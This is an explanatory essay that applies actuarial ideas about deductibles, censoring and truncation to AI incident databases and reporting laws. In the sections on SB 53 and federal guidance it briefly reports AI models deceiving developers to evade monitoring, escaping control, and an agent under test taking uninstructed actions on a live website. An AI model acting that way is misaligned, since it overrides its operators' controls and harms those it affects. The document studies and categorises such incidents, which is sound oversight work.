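# Should AI Incident Databases Record Harms Below a Reporting Threshold? Per-Loss and Per-Payment Records and the Estimation of Severity

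## Recording every loss and recording only the losses that are paid

An AI incident database collects reports of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, such as a crash involving a self-driving car, a wrongful arrest after a false face match, or savings lost to a scam that used a cloned voice. Researchers, regulators and insurers use these databases to estimate the frequency of incidents, which is the number in a given period, and their severity. Severity is the size of the harm from one incident, measured in money, injuries or a rating. Reporting rules often set a threshold, a size or kind of harm below which nobody has to report, so the database consists mostly of incidents above it.

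A forecaster who sees only those large incidents cannot tell how many harmful incidents occurred or what they usually cost. Suppose the file for last year holds 32 reports with an average loss of $30,000. There may have been 32 harmful incidents in all, or there may have been a thousand or thirty thousand, of which only 32 were reported. The $30,000 may be what an AI failure usually costs, or only what it costs when it is bad enough to report.

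Insurers know this gap well because a policy with a deductible hides small accidents from them, and actuaries have exact terms for what is missing. Actuaries devised these terms for insurance claims, so applying them to AI incidents is an analogy in which the reporting threshold corresponds to the deductible.

### Payment per loss and payment per payment

Let X be the loss from one accident and d the deductible, the amount that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything. With a deductible of $10,000, a loss of $15,000 leads to a payment of $5,000, and a loss of $6,000 leads to none. The question is how to enter the $6,000 accident in the books. *Frequency and Severity with Coverage Modifications*, a chapter of the actuarial textbook *Loss Models*, separates two variables:

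- The payment per loss, Yᴸ, is 0 if X is at most d, and X − d if X is greater than d.
- The payment per payment, Yᴾ, is undefined if X is at most d, and X − d if X is greater than d.

Only the treatment of small accidents differs, but a zero enters an average and an undefined value does not. Take n accidents, of which m exceed the deductible. The insurer pays out the same total on either reckoning. Dividing that total by n gives the average payment per loss, and dividing it by m gives the average payment per payment. The ratio m/n estimates the chance that a loss exceeds the deductible, so the two means stand in a fixed relation:

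E[Yᴸ] = P(X > d) × E[Yᴾ]

If one accident in twenty exceeds the deductible, the per-payment mean is twenty times the per-loss mean, although both describe the same accidents.

A second formula, which *Modeling Claim Severity*, a chapter of the open textbook *Loss Data Analytics*, gives for the per-loss mean, matters more for AI than it may seem to. The mean is the area under the curve P(X > x) from x = d upward:

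E[Yᴸ] = ∫ P(X > x) dx, taken from d to infinity

The integral begins at d, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution below the deductible. The insurer pays nothing for an accident that costs $200 or one that costs $9,000, so it can price its policy without knowing how large the small accidents were. A forecaster of harm does need to know, because people bear those losses.

### Three kinds of record

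Insurance losses can be recorded in three ways. A complete record gives the size of every loss. A per-loss record counts every accident but omits the sizes of losses at or below the deductible. A per-payment record includes only accidents that cost more than the deductible. Per-loss data are often described simply as registering every accident, which is nearly right but suggests that they are complete.

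*Robust Estimation of Loss Models for Truncated and Censored Severity Data* (Poudyal and Brazauskas, 2022) describes three kinds of loss data. Complete data give the full size of every loss, which actuaries call the "ground-up" loss, but the paper notes that such data are not common in claims work. Censored data, such as a per-loss record, include the number of losses outside some range but not their values. Truncated data, such as a per-payment record, don't include even the number.

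Five invented accidents and a threshold of $10,000 show the difference.

| Accident | Complete record | Per-loss record (censored) | Per-payment record (truncated) | Insurer's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,000 | $10,000 or less | no entry | $0 |
| B | $3,000 | $10,000 or less | no entry | $0 |
| C | $6,000 | $10,000 or less | no entry | $0 |
| D | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
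| E | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |

The complete record shows that the five accidents cost $66,000, an average of $13,200. The per-loss record gives the right number of accidents and places the total between $55,000 and $85,000, because D and E cost $55,000 and A, B and C together cost between nothing and $30,000. The per-payment record has two entries with an average of $27,500, and its reader cannot tell that any rows are missing.

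The last column confirms the relation between the means. The insurer pays $35,000 in total, which averages $7,000 per accident and $17,500 per payment. Two of the five accidents exceed the deductible, so the mean per accident is 0.4 × $17,500 = $7,000.

That column also shows a small difference between insurance and incident reporting. An insurer with an ordinary deductible records only the excess over d, so accident D appears as $5,000, whereas an incident report would normally give the whole harm, $15,000. A franchise deductible, under which the insurer pays nothing for a loss up to d and the full amount of any larger loss, is closer to incident reporting. Both kinds of deductible leave out the same accidents, and *Modeling Claim Severity* notes that subtracting a known constant matters little for estimation. It does change the averages, so "the mean of reported incidents" below always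 refers to full sizes.

In a Scandinavian actuarial journal in 1949, Anders Hald observed that statisticians had been using "truncation" for both situations, and proposed "censored" for the one in which the unmeasured values are still counted. According to *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (C)*, Hald credited the word to J. E. Kerrich.

The kind of record an analyst gets depends a good deal on where the data come from. Poudyal and Brazauskas associate per-loss data with an insurer's own files and per-payment data with files bought from a third party. Their example of truncation is ORX Loss Data, a shared database of banking industry losses that collects only those above a set amount. Public AI incident databases resemble the third party, since the people who run them are usually outside the organisations where the incidents happen.

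Even an insurer's own files may fall short of a true per-loss record, because policyholders have little reason to report a loss that the insurer won't pay. Poudyal and Brazauskas expect to find the number of policies without a claim in those files, and such a policy may have had a small accident or none. The per-loss variable is easy to define, but someone has to report the losses that receive no payment.

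### What the threshold leaves alone, and what it may not

The three-way distinction lets a forecaster identify what is missing, but actuaries add an assumption to reason from what remains. *The impact of individual policy modifications on aggregate payments*, another passage from the actuarial textbook literature, assumes that the terms of the policy change the payments but not the distribution of ground-up losses. *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims* (2019) similarly assumes that the censoring or truncation is external and not a product of the losses. It also shows that the per-payment case is harder because the deductible distorts both the number of accidents and the sizes that the insurer sees, whereas in the per-loss case it distorts only the sizes.

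The assumption can fail close to the threshold. It seems to have done so in what may be the earliest attempt to analyse a truncated record, Francis Galton's 1897 study of the speeds of American trotting horses. The register he used admitted only horses that could trot a mile within 2 minutes 30 seconds, so the number of slower horses was unknown. Karl Pearson, in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, reports that the entries in the last second before the limit did not fit with the rest. Either the registrars allowed some grace to horses that were slightly too slow, or owners saw no reason to press a horse once it had qualified. Galton discarded those entries, fitted part of a normal curve to the remainder, and got a median of 2 minutes 26 seconds for the 982 records of 1893. Later statisticians applied more exact methods to the 1893 data and put the mean at 2 minutes 28 seconds. The mean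 and median of a normal curve are equal, so the two estimates differ by two seconds, and the later one is only two seconds below the limit.

People who file AI incident reports have reasons to care whether an event falls above or below the reporting threshold. A company that could reasonably estimate a loss at either $9,000 or $11,000 may prefer the lower figure if the higher one triggers a report. How much this happens is an empirical question, and the arithmetic below assumes that it doesn't.

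### A thousand invented incidents

The five accidents served to define the terms, but they are too few to show how much a threshold can leave out. Suppose that AI systems cause 1,000 harmful incidents in a year, that the losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000, and that the law requires a report only when the loss exceeds $10,000.

A Pareto distribution describes quantities of which most are small and a few are enormous. The economist Vilfredo Pareto used it for wealth, and actuaries use it for large insurance claims; Poudyal and Brazauskas fit it to Norwegian fire losses. It has a minimum, x₀, and an exponent, α, and the chance that a loss exceeds some amount x is

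P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^α

The exponent α, also called the tail parameter, determines how quickly losses become rarer as their size increases. Here α is 1.5, so each time the amount grows tenfold, the number of losses above it shrinks by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. Of the 1,000 incidents, about 32 exceed $10,000, about one exceeds $100,000, and the chance that any exceeds $1 million is roughly 3 percent. The tail is the part of the distribution that covers the rare, very large harms, and a lower exponent would make it heavier.

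The first of those numbers determines the size of the public record. Lee and Frees (2016) prove in *General Insurance Deductible Ratemaking* that the expected number of observed claims is the expected number of losses multiplied by P(X > d), provided that the number of losses and their sizes are independent. Here that is 1,000 × 0.0316, or about 32.

The mean of a Pareto distribution is αx₀/(α − 1) when α is greater than 1. For all the incidents, the mean is 1.5 × $1,000 / 0.5 = $3,000. The losses above the threshold also follow a Pareto distribution with the same exponent, but their minimum is the threshold, so their mean is 1.5 × $10,000 / 0.5 = $30,000.

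| | All incidents | Reported (above $10,000) | Unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 1,000 | 32 | 968 |
| Mean harm | $3,000 | $30,000 | about $2,120 |
| Total harm | $3,000,000 | about $949,000 | about $2,051,000 |
| Share of total harm | 100% | 32% | 68% |

The reported incidents make up about 3 percent of the total and account for about 32 percent of the harm. On average, a reported incident does far more harm than an unreported one. But about two thirds of the harm comes from incidents that nobody had to report, most of them too small to attract attention on their own.

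A forecaster who assumed the 32 reports covered every incident would underestimate the number of incidents by a factor of 32 and overestimate the average harm by a factor of ten. The two errors partly cancel, so the estimate of total harm would be a bit under a third of the true figure. The error would be larger if the forecaster learned from another source that there were 1,000 incidents and multiplied that number by the reported average. The estimate would then be $30 million, ten times the true total, because the count includes every incident while the average includes only the reported ones.

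All these figures are expected values, and a real batch of 1,000 losses would seldom average exactly $3,000. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 or less has no finite variance. Most batches would average somewhat less than $3,000, and an occasional batch with one huge loss would average far more.

The share of harm above the threshold also depends heavily on the exponent α, whose value here is invented. If α were 1.2, the reported incidents would account for about 63 percent of the harm, compared with 10 percent if it were 2. Anyone who believes that large incidents cause nearly all of the harm, or very little of it, is implicitly making an assumption about α.

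Worse for the forecaster, the 32 reports don't reveal which thousand, or which thirty thousand, they came from. Keep the exponent at 1.5 and change only the size of the smallest harm:

| Smallest harm | All incidents | Mean harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 32 | $30,000 | $0.95 million |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | $3,000 | $3.0 million |
| $100 | about 31,600 | $300 | $9.5 million |

In every row, about 32 incidents exceed $10,000, and those 32 follow the same distribution with the same average. The per-payment record would therefore look the same in all three worlds, even though total harm varies tenfold. A per-loss record would distinguish them because it would show no small incidents in the first world, 968 in the second and more than 31,000 in the third. Statisticians can correct a truncated record only by making assumptions about the missing part.

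The dollar amounts are also a simplification. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for how insurers might cover AI agents, notes that public incident databases rarely if ever include exact dollar costs. Ratings are more common. The MIT AI Incident Tracker scores each incident on ten dimensions of harm, including physical, financial and privacy harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses 1,498 incidents from the tracker, treats these scores as ordinal, so a harm scored 4 is worse than one scored 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The reasoning about missing counts and missing sizes still applies to such scores, but they can't be meaningfully added until somebody assigns weights to them.

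### Four things a forecaster might want to know

Whether a truncated record is good enough depends on what the forecaster wants to estimate, and people who disagree about reporting rules are often trying to estimate different quantities.

A regulator who wants to know whether a new model fails more often than the old one needs a count of incidents, preferably relative to exposure, the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. The sizes of the harms hardly matter for this, so a per-loss record works as well as a complete one. This is much of the appeal of a compromise in which companies count the small harms and describe only the large ones.

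Estimating average harm requires the sizes of the small incidents as well as their number, because in the running example 968 of every 1,000 incidents being averaged fall below the threshold. The case for recording every harm with its size is easiest to make here, at least if we ignore the cost of collecting the reports.

An insurer or a finance ministry would want to know the total harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calculates expected loss as severity × probability × usage, or average harm times frequency per unit of exposure times exposure. The formula is sound only if severity and probability describe the same set of incidents. An insurer that took probability from a log of every failure and severity from a register of serious ones would repeat the tenfold error above.

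Counts and totals can also move differently over time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares the number of automated-vehicle incidents between 2014 and 2025 with a total that weights each incident by severity. The count had levelled off, so it gave no reason to look further, but the weighted total showed a weak upward trend (p = 0.078). That trend is too uncertain to rely on, because a few events and the choice of weights can sway the result. About 96 percent of the incidents were rated "Negligible" or "Minor", and only three were "Substantial", each with a weight of 10.

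Small incidents may be of little use for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, a loss larger than any so far, and a forecaster might gladly trade 968 brief entries for better accounts of the 32 large incidents. The case for recording only large harms, and correcting for the gap, is strongest for someone who cares mainly about the tail. It assumes that the large incidents in the record are a fair sample of the large incidents in the world, which some critics doubt. An incident of any size enters a database only if somebody notices it, traces it to an AI system and chooses to report it. The chance that all this happens, the reporting probability, may vary with the kind of harm and the kind of victim as much as with the amount. In the running example, every loss above $10,000 reaches the record. If only half of them did, and the missing half were of a different sort, lowering the threshold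 would not bring them back.

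## What AI incident databases and reporting laws record

The $10,000 threshold in the running example is more clear-cut than most real rules. Editors of a public database include whatever they judge to be an AI harm. A company in California must decide whether its model escaped control and injured somebody, and a company in the European Union must decide whether the harm was "serious". The rule determines which kind of record a forecaster gets, and sometimes whether the record includes the sizes of the harms.

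### Public databases

The AI Incident Database launched in November 2020. Its editors work mainly from press stories, legal allegations and other public documents, so they can add an incident without the company's cooperation. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) quotes a working definition from the editors' guide, which adds that the harm must be to people, property or the environment. Neither definition sets a minimum amount of harm. Near harm is enough, which is why Uber's self-driving cars running red lights appear as Incident 8.

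AI incident databases do include some quite small harms. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database listed a case in which an AI medical scribe wrongly wrote in an Australian patient's notes that she used psychedelic mushrooms (Incident 1695). The error distressed her but probably cost little money. It reached the database because a national broadcaster ran the story, and most errors of that size presumably never become news. In practice, the threshold for inclusion is publicity, which is only loosely related to the size of the harm.

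The database held more than 300 incidents in 2022 and more than 750 in 2024. By 19 September 2026 its incident identifiers had reached 1697, though the number of entries may be somewhat lower. Incidents may be added long after the harm. Those added that week included a Kansas police lieutenant's arrest in 2022 and a knife attack in Zurich in October 2024, which the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. The count for any recent year will therefore omit an unknown number of incidents that have happened but have not yet been recorded. Actuaries call such losses "incurred but not reported".

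Two lesser categories cover material that doesn't fit the main one. McGregor and colleagues proposed one of them, the "issue", after reports that didn't qualify as incidents had accumulated in the review queue for two years. An issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. At least nine of the reports concerned face recognition at Israeli checkpoints, and the editors were holding them until they had a known misidentification of a Palestinian to record. An issue is therefore a risk, and a forecaster can't learn from a count of issues how many small harms have occurred.

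The "variant", which has more to do with frequency, is a repeat of a known incident, with the same AI systems, the same causes and similar harm. Editors would soon run out of time if they had to investigate every repeat as a new incident, so McGregor and colleagues suggested filing repeats under the original with an extra number, such as 101.7 for the seventh repeat of Incident 101. If people had submitted every repeat, the database would have come close to a per-loss record for known kinds of failure, with a full description of the original and a brief entry for each later case. But somebody has to notice and submit each repeat, and Paeth and colleagues observe that a chatbot with millions of users can harm thousands of them through an error that is rare in any single conversation.

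Editors must also decide how many events to combine in one entry. Incident 101 covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Incident 711 covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Combining events changes both the frequency and the average severity that a forecaster would calculate. Suppose that one faulty system costs five customers $6,000 each. Five entries give a frequency of five and an average severity of $6,000, whereas a single entry gives a frequency of one and a severity of $30,000. Under a $10,000 reporting threshold, the combined loss would be reported but the five separate losses would not.

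The database most resembles a per-payment record of the three kinds, because it doesn't show how many harms it leaves out. It is weaker than an insurer's per-payment file, though, because an insurer knows what it paid on every claim, while Paeth and colleagues report that editors often can't establish how many people an incident harmed. They expect some gaps to remain even where the law requires reporting, because logs may be missing or corrupt and nobody can be certain what would have happened without the AI system.

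The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect news stories and group those about the same event. It separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Paeth and colleagues plan to align their "issues" with these hazards. Automation lets the monitor cover far more news than human editors could read, but it still misses harms that no news outlet covers, so its record is also truncated. Its totals are not comparable with those of the AI Incident Database because the two projects decide differently what counts as one event.

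The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so it is not an independent source of incidents. According to MIT, the model agrees with expert consensus about as much as two human experts agree with each other. The tracker misses any incident that the database misses, and a trend that appears in both rests on the same evidence. Of the 1,498 incidents in the export of 10 June 2026, the largest group, 567, involved malicious actors such as scammers. MIT places only 2 percent of incidents before deployment, so the tracker offers little information about what happens while companies train and test their models, a period that some of the newer legal rules target.

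### State laws on frontier models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and the statute lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
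- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or an act such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight; or evaded control. The figures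 therefore apply directly to the second and fourth items in the list, while any bodily injury can satisfy the other two.

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It does not have to give the number of people hurt or the cost. A developer may mention these in the description, so reports of similar incidents could differ in whether they include a usable measure of size.

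The public will see less than the state does, because the reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts the reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised and aggregated information once a year, which might be only a count of incidents by type. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models.

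New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but has a shorter reporting deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, gives the deadline as 72 hours and notes that the final version shares some key definitions with California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, whereas California's period starts at discovery. IRMI, an insurance trade publisher, lists the same four required items as in California, none of which is the size of the harm.

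A short deadline helps an agency respond to an emergency, but it makes the first estimate of severity less reliable. After 72 hours, injured people may still be in hospital, and a company that has lost data may not know whose data it was. Insurers revise claims for years as costs become clear. California allows developers to amend their reports but does not require them to, so an early guess could remain the final figure.

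Developers may also report incidents elsewhere instead of to California. The state's agency can designate federal laws or guidance with equivalent or stricter standards, and a developer that follows them counts as complying with the state law, even if they don't require a report to California. If developers took this route, California's annual count could fall even if the number of incidents did not. Davis Polk describes a similar power in New York.

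Illinois is to follow in 2027 with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, names Illinois and New York as states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired. It says SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and it lists how to sort incident information among the design choices California still faces. Because the law is meant to generate evidence, the lack of a field for the size of the harm is a greater drawback than it would be in a law meant only to warn of danger.

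### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of harms. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
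- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, to notify the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report once it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

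Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show compliance, sets deadlines for an initial report: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harms. The Code also asks for a description of the harm and of those affected, which gives a forecaster more information than the four items in a California report.

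A breach of fundamental rights does not have to reach a minimum size to be reportable. A hiring system that unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her sex could cause a reportable incident, while a faulty trading tool that loses a firm €50,000 might not, depending on whether the authorities regard the loss as serious harm to property. Companies and regulators will have to decide case by case what counts as "serious", and their decisions may differ between countries.

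### Control incidents and near misses

US federal guidance from October 2026 starts from the AI system's behaviour and doesn't require harm. The federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for such systems.

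A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an attacker tricked the agent with a hidden instruction, the action counts as instructed and falls outside the definition. The agencies define a control near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

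Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. In his example, an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. This event seems to match none of California's four kinds of incident.

In ordinary safety language, a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and many control incidents would qualify. A federal near miss is one step further from harm. An agent that tries a forbidden network connection and is blocked may have had a control near miss. If it connects but does no damage, that is a control incident, and harm would be a third stage. A forecaster who pooled federal near misses with Uber's red lights would be combining events at different distances from harm.

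Near misses also differ from small harms. A log of 968 blocked connections contains no information about 968 people who each lost $2,000, because the blocked connections caused no loss and may have different causes from the events that did. Such a log could help a developer estimate how often its controls are needed, particularly if the developer also records how many hours its agents ran.

The agencies advise organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and list incident severity scores as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, one laboratory may rate an incident "moderate" that another would rate "severe". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, also lists incident information sharing as future work.

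| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report | Is anything below the trigger counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; the public gets an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Not required |
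| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident with a model posing systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general count |
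| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Control incident | None that binds, as the practices are voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA, if the developer shares it | Near misses, if the developer shares them |

None of these rules produces a per-loss record of harm. The state and European laws yield truncated data, and the federal guidance adds a lower tier that holds only close calls. In the running example, the 968 incidents that cost $10,000 or less would go uncounted under every row of the table unless they met a trigger for some reason other than cost. (Rules for crashes of automated vehicles are an exception, as they can reach minor collisions.)

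### Thresholds that aren't amounts

An insurance deductible leaves out losses below a set amount, so the insurer knows that every missing loss is smaller than every recorded one. Most AI rules sort by the kind of harm or its cause, so an unreported harm can be larger than a reported one, and no value of the deductible d would reproduce the pattern of missing records. Under SB 53, a frontier model that escapes control and breaks one person's arm triggers a report. A model that steals $900 million without human oversight, injures nobody and doesn't deceive its developer appears not to, because the loss is under $1 billion. A wrongful arrest that follows a false face match will usually be outside the law, however much harm it does, because few face recognition systems come near the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations.

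The simplest actuarial correction, dividing the number of reports by the probability of qualifying, therefore fails when the reporting rule depends on the kind of incident. It works in the running example, where dividing the 32 reports by P(X > d), which is 0.0316, gives about 1,000 incidents, because the same probability applies to every incident. Otherwise, each kind of incident has its own probability, and the forecaster needs to know all of them. Reports of injuries from loss of control can't be scaled up to estimate the number of scams. A scam of any ordinary size may have no chance of qualifying, in which case the correction would require dividing by zero.

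Words such as "serious" and "significant" cause a subtler problem than a deductible does, because the chance that a loss enters the record probably rises gradually with the harm instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at d. Suppose, for illustration, that a loss of $10,000 has a 10 percent chance of being reported and that this chance rises with the square root of the loss, reaching 100 percent at $1 million. In the running example, the density of losses is proportional to x^(−2.5). Multiplying it by the reporting probability, which is proportional to x^0.5, gives x^(−2). Between $10,000 and $1 million, the reported losses would then look like a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.0 instead of the true 1.5. The forecaster would think the tail much heavier than it is and could not detect the error from the shape of the reported data.

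### Ratings in place of sizes

All of these calculations also need a measured X, but the MIT tracker has only ordinal ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* reports that in the June 2026 export these run from 0 to 5, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm on each dimension. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 and ten are rated 5.

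Many of the 1,166 ratings of 1 for financial harm may represent no loss rather than a small one. One of the paper's sample rows describes an incident that harmed airline passengers and crew. It has a 4 for direct physical harm and a 1 for inferred harm to privacy, though nothing in the row suggests that anyone's privacy suffered. If a 1 can mean "none worth mentioning", the lowest rating covers both small harms and absent ones, and a count of 1s cannot be used as the missing count of small losses.

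The difference in harm between ratings matters even more. Among the 1,166 incidents rated 1 and the ten rated 5, the ten worst account for about 4 percent of the combined harm if each incident is weighted by its rating. If each step on the scale instead means ten times as much harm, a 5 represents 10,000 times as much harm as a 1, and the same ten incidents account for about 99 percent. Both sets of weights are invented, and the ratings provide no basis for choosing between them.

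The estimated tail also depends on how much harm each rating step represents. If losses follow a Pareto distribution that starts at rating 1, the share of incidents rated 5, which is 10/1,498, equals (x₀/x)^α, where x₀ is the harm at rating 1 and x is the harm at rating 5. If each step doubles the harm, a 5 is 16 times as harmful as a 1 and α is about 1.8. If each step multiplies the harm by ten, α is about 0.54. A Pareto distribution has an infinite mean when α is 1 or less, so the doubling scale gives a finite average loss, but the tenfold scale gives no average that a forecaster could use.

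Without any weights, an analyst can still report what share of incidents were rated 4 or higher, or whether that share rose between two years, provided that the raters and the intake stayed the same. The Lorenz Zonoids paper also compares how far ratings for different kinds of harm tend towards the top of the scale. For direct harm, malicious content scores highest, at 0.36, and environmental harm lowest, at 0.25. These scores can help rank the kinds of harm, but multiplying a score by a number of incidents would not give the total harm.

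To get totals, somebody has to tie the ratings to amounts, for example by defining a 3 as a loss between $10,000 and $100,000. The ratings then become censored data of a familiar sort, in which each loss lies somewhere between two known limits. If n_k incidents fall in the band from c_(k−1) to c_k, and F(x) is the chance that a loss is at most x, a statistician can choose the severity distribution that maximises

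L = ∏ [F(c_k) − F(c_(k−1))]^(n_k)

The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the observed ratings. This method works well with wide bands in the middle of the scale. It works less well at the top because a rating of 5 has no upper limit, so a loss of $2 billion and one of $200 billion would receive the same rating. Ten incidents of direct financial harm are rated 5, and their sizes would be the most informative about how heavy the tail is.

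## The case for recording only harms above a stated threshold

None of the AI rules described above works like a simple deductible, but a legislature could write one that required reports of every harm above $10,000, including its size, and excluded the rest. This would produce a per-payment record. Defenders of such a rule can argue that leaving out harms below a known threshold loses information but need not bias estimates of severity. Banks have long recorded their losses from fraud, errors and system failures this way, and their statisticians have a standard method of accounting for the missing losses.

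### Correcting for a known threshold

The mistake to avoid is treating the reported losses as ordinary draws from the severity distribution. Let f(x) be the density of that distribution and F(x) the chance that a loss is at most x. A loss enters the record only if it exceeds the threshold d, which happens with probability 1 − F(d). Among the losses that do enter, the density is therefore

f(x | X > d) = f(x) / [1 − F(d)], for x > d

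The division makes the probabilities of all recordable losses add up to 1. For m reported losses, the likelihood is the product of these conditional densities:

L = ∏ { f(xᵢ) / [1 − F(d)] }

The statistician then chooses the parameters that maximize L. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (Shevchenko, 2008) recommends this as the consistent way to adjust for missing losses, assuming they come from the same distribution as the reported ones.

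For a Pareto distribution the algebra is short. The density is αx₀^α / x^(α+1), and the chance of exceeding d is (x₀/d)^α. Dividing one by the other gives αd^α / x^(α+1), so the smallest harm, x₀, cancels out. The value of α that maximises the likelihood is

α̂ = m / Σ ln(xᵢ/d)

The estimated exponent is one divided by the average logarithm of the ratio of each loss to the threshold. In the running example, that average should be about 0.667, which gives the true exponent of 1.5. A forecaster who forgot the threshold and fitted a Pareto distribution starting at $1,000 to the same 32 reports would divide each loss by $1,000 instead. The average logarithm would then be 2.97 and the estimated exponent 0.34, which implies an infinite mean.

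The frequency correction, which earlier turned 32 reports back into 1,000 incidents, then gives λ, the average number of incidents a year:

λ̂ = (average number of reports a year) / [1 − F(d)]

*Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold* (2009) shows that, when the threshold is constant, an analyst can estimate the severity parameters without using the frequency and then apply this division.

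However, leaving out harms below the threshold loses information. The standard error of α̂ is roughly α/√m, which is about 0.27 with 32 reports and would be about 0.05 with all 1,000 incidents. The next table gives the forecasts if the estimated exponent is right, or is off by one standard error in either direction.

| Estimated exponent | Inferred incidents | Inferred mean harm | Inferred total harm | Average wait for a loss above $1 million |
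|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 | about 540 | about $5,350 | $2.9 million | 9 years |
| 1.50 | 1,000 | $3,000 | $3.0 million | 32 years |
| 1.77 | about 1,860 | about $2,300 | $4.3 million | 110 years |

The inferred number of incidents more than triples from the top row to the bottom, and chance variation in the number of reports would widen the range a little. Total harm varies less than the count, because a higher exponent implies more incidents but smaller ones. But an exponent two standard errors below 1.5 is under 1, which makes the mean harm per incident infinite, and therefore the expected total as well.

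Except in the last column, every figure in the table also depends on the forecaster knowing that the smallest harm is $1,000, which can't be learned from the record. A defender of the threshold can avoid this by instead estimating the number of incidents costing more than $1,000. That number is useful whether or not smaller incidents exist, and if the Pareto shape holds down to $1,000, it equals the number of reports multiplied by 10^α. The forecaster is still extrapolating over a tenfold range of sizes with no data, and whether one distribution covers both small and large harms is an empirical question.

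### What happens to banks that ignore the threshold

Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly (2007), in *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty*, calculated how much the correction changes the capital that a bank must hold against operational risk, meaning losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. The rules of the time required enough capital to cover the 0.999 quantile of annual losses, the total that a bank's losses would exceed in only one year in a thousand.

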